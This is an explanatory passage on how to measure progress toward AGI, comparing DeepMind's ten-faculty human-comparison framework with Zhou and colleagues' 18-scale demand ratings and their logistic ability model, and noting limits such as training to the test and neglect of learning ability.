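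Google DeepMind's later framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, including Morris and Shane Legg, 2026), comes closer to a usable test. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

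Burnell and colleagues propose that examiners give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to the AI system and to a representative sample of adults who have completed secondary school. For each faculty, the examiners would report the percentage of people the system outperformed. They would keep the tasks private, and an independent body would check both the tasks and the results. The examiners would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, so a system that kept good notes could get credit for memory.

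A system above the human median on all ten faculties would have a better profile than most people, though Burnell and colleagues describe it as matching at least half of the sample. Only about one person in 1,000 would be above the median on all ten if the scores were unrelated, or one in 11 if every pair correlated at 0.5 and the scores followed normal distributions. A system that fell below the median on one faculty might therefore be no more uneven than a typical adult.

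The paper contains only invented profiles, because good tests for several faculties don't exist yet. The largest gaps are in learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a competition to build the missing evaluations.

Creativity is not one of the ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues consider it hard to measure objectively because the quality of a new idea is largely a matter of opinion and varies by field. They test only related abilities, such as cognitive flexibility. Hassabis's company has thus proposed a measure of AGI that would not directly test what his Einstein test is designed to detect.

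### Rating what a task demands

Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues rate tasks and systems on the same 18 scales instead of using a single total. The scales include logical reasoning, social understanding and knowledge of natural science. Each question gets a level on every scale, from 0 to 5 or more. For example, a puzzle about someone's false belief might be level 4 for social understanding and level 0 for arithmetic.

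GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people. To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues take the questions on which no other demand is higher, and find the level at which the model succeeds half the time. They do this by fitting an S-shaped curve, which in its usual form is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(a − d)))

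where a is the model's ability, d is the question's demand and k sets how steeply success falls as questions get harder. Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. If k were 1.5, it would answer 88% of level 3 questions correctly and 26% of level 5 questions.

The model's average score on these questions was 62%. Zhou and colleagues calculate that adding many copies of the hardest ones would lower the average to under 40%, while its ability estimate would stay at 4.3, because the estimate is meant not to depend on the mix of questions. Unlike a general factor, it also doesn't depend on which other models took the test.

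With both sets of ratings, one can predict a model's results on questions it has not seen. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because it needs 4 on the second scale and has only 2. Its high ability on the third scale doesn't make up for this, and its low ability on the first is irrelevant because the question demands nothing there. Since the abilities that matter depend on the question, the prediction doesn't require a fixed set of weights.

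To improve accuracy, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical predictor for each of 15 language models, using the demand ratings and how easy each answer was to guess. On familiar kinds of task, these predictors distinguished successes from failures about as well as the best alternatives, which used the questions' text directly. On new tasks and benchmarks, they did considerably better. This is stronger evidence than most profiles have, because the predictions could have been wrong. The study has since appeared in *Nature*, according to Microsoft's *ADeLe*.

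But the questions are all text, and most demand no social understanding or spatial reasoning, so the battery gives a poor estimate of a model's breadth. Questions that demand more of one ability also tend to demand more of others, which makes it harder to tell which ability caused a failure. On these scales, discovering relativity would place high demands on physics and abstraction and none on many other abilities, so even a flawless performance would leave much of a model's ability profile unmeasured.

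### Human categories and the ability to learn

Abilities that distinguish people may not be useful for describing machines. Zhou and colleagues leave out working memory and processing speed because they think these reveal little about AI systems, while Hendrycks and colleagues give those two abilities 20 of their 100 points. Burnell and colleagues measure speed separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They expect that some human faculties will be irrelevant to machines and that machines will have some faculties people lack. They argue that a framework can still specify what a system should be able to do without assuming that the system works the way a human does. This is reasonable for testing whether machines match people, but it gives no credit for abilities outside the list.

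Developers can also train for a published set of tests. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rephrasing the questions or using similar ones, which would expose a model that had memorised answers. A model that had practised on thousands of tasks of the same kind would still go undetected, and ARC-AGI's designers found that keeping the questions private does not solve this. Zhou and colleagues rate how unusual each question is so that they can account for familiarity when a model succeeds.

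A profile of current skills can be broad even if the system has stopped learning, so Chollet's distinction between skill and the ability to acquire it applies to many skills as much as to one. All three groups at least partly anticipated this. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) shows that the levels of AGI count learning new skills among a general system's tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues test memory storage and the inference of unfamiliar rules, and Burnell and colleagues make learning a separate faculty. But each treats learning as one item among several, although it determines how long the rest of the profile will stay accurate. Examiners could give a system a fixed amount of instruction in its weakest abilities and then repeat the whole battery to see what it had learned and whether it had forgotten anything.
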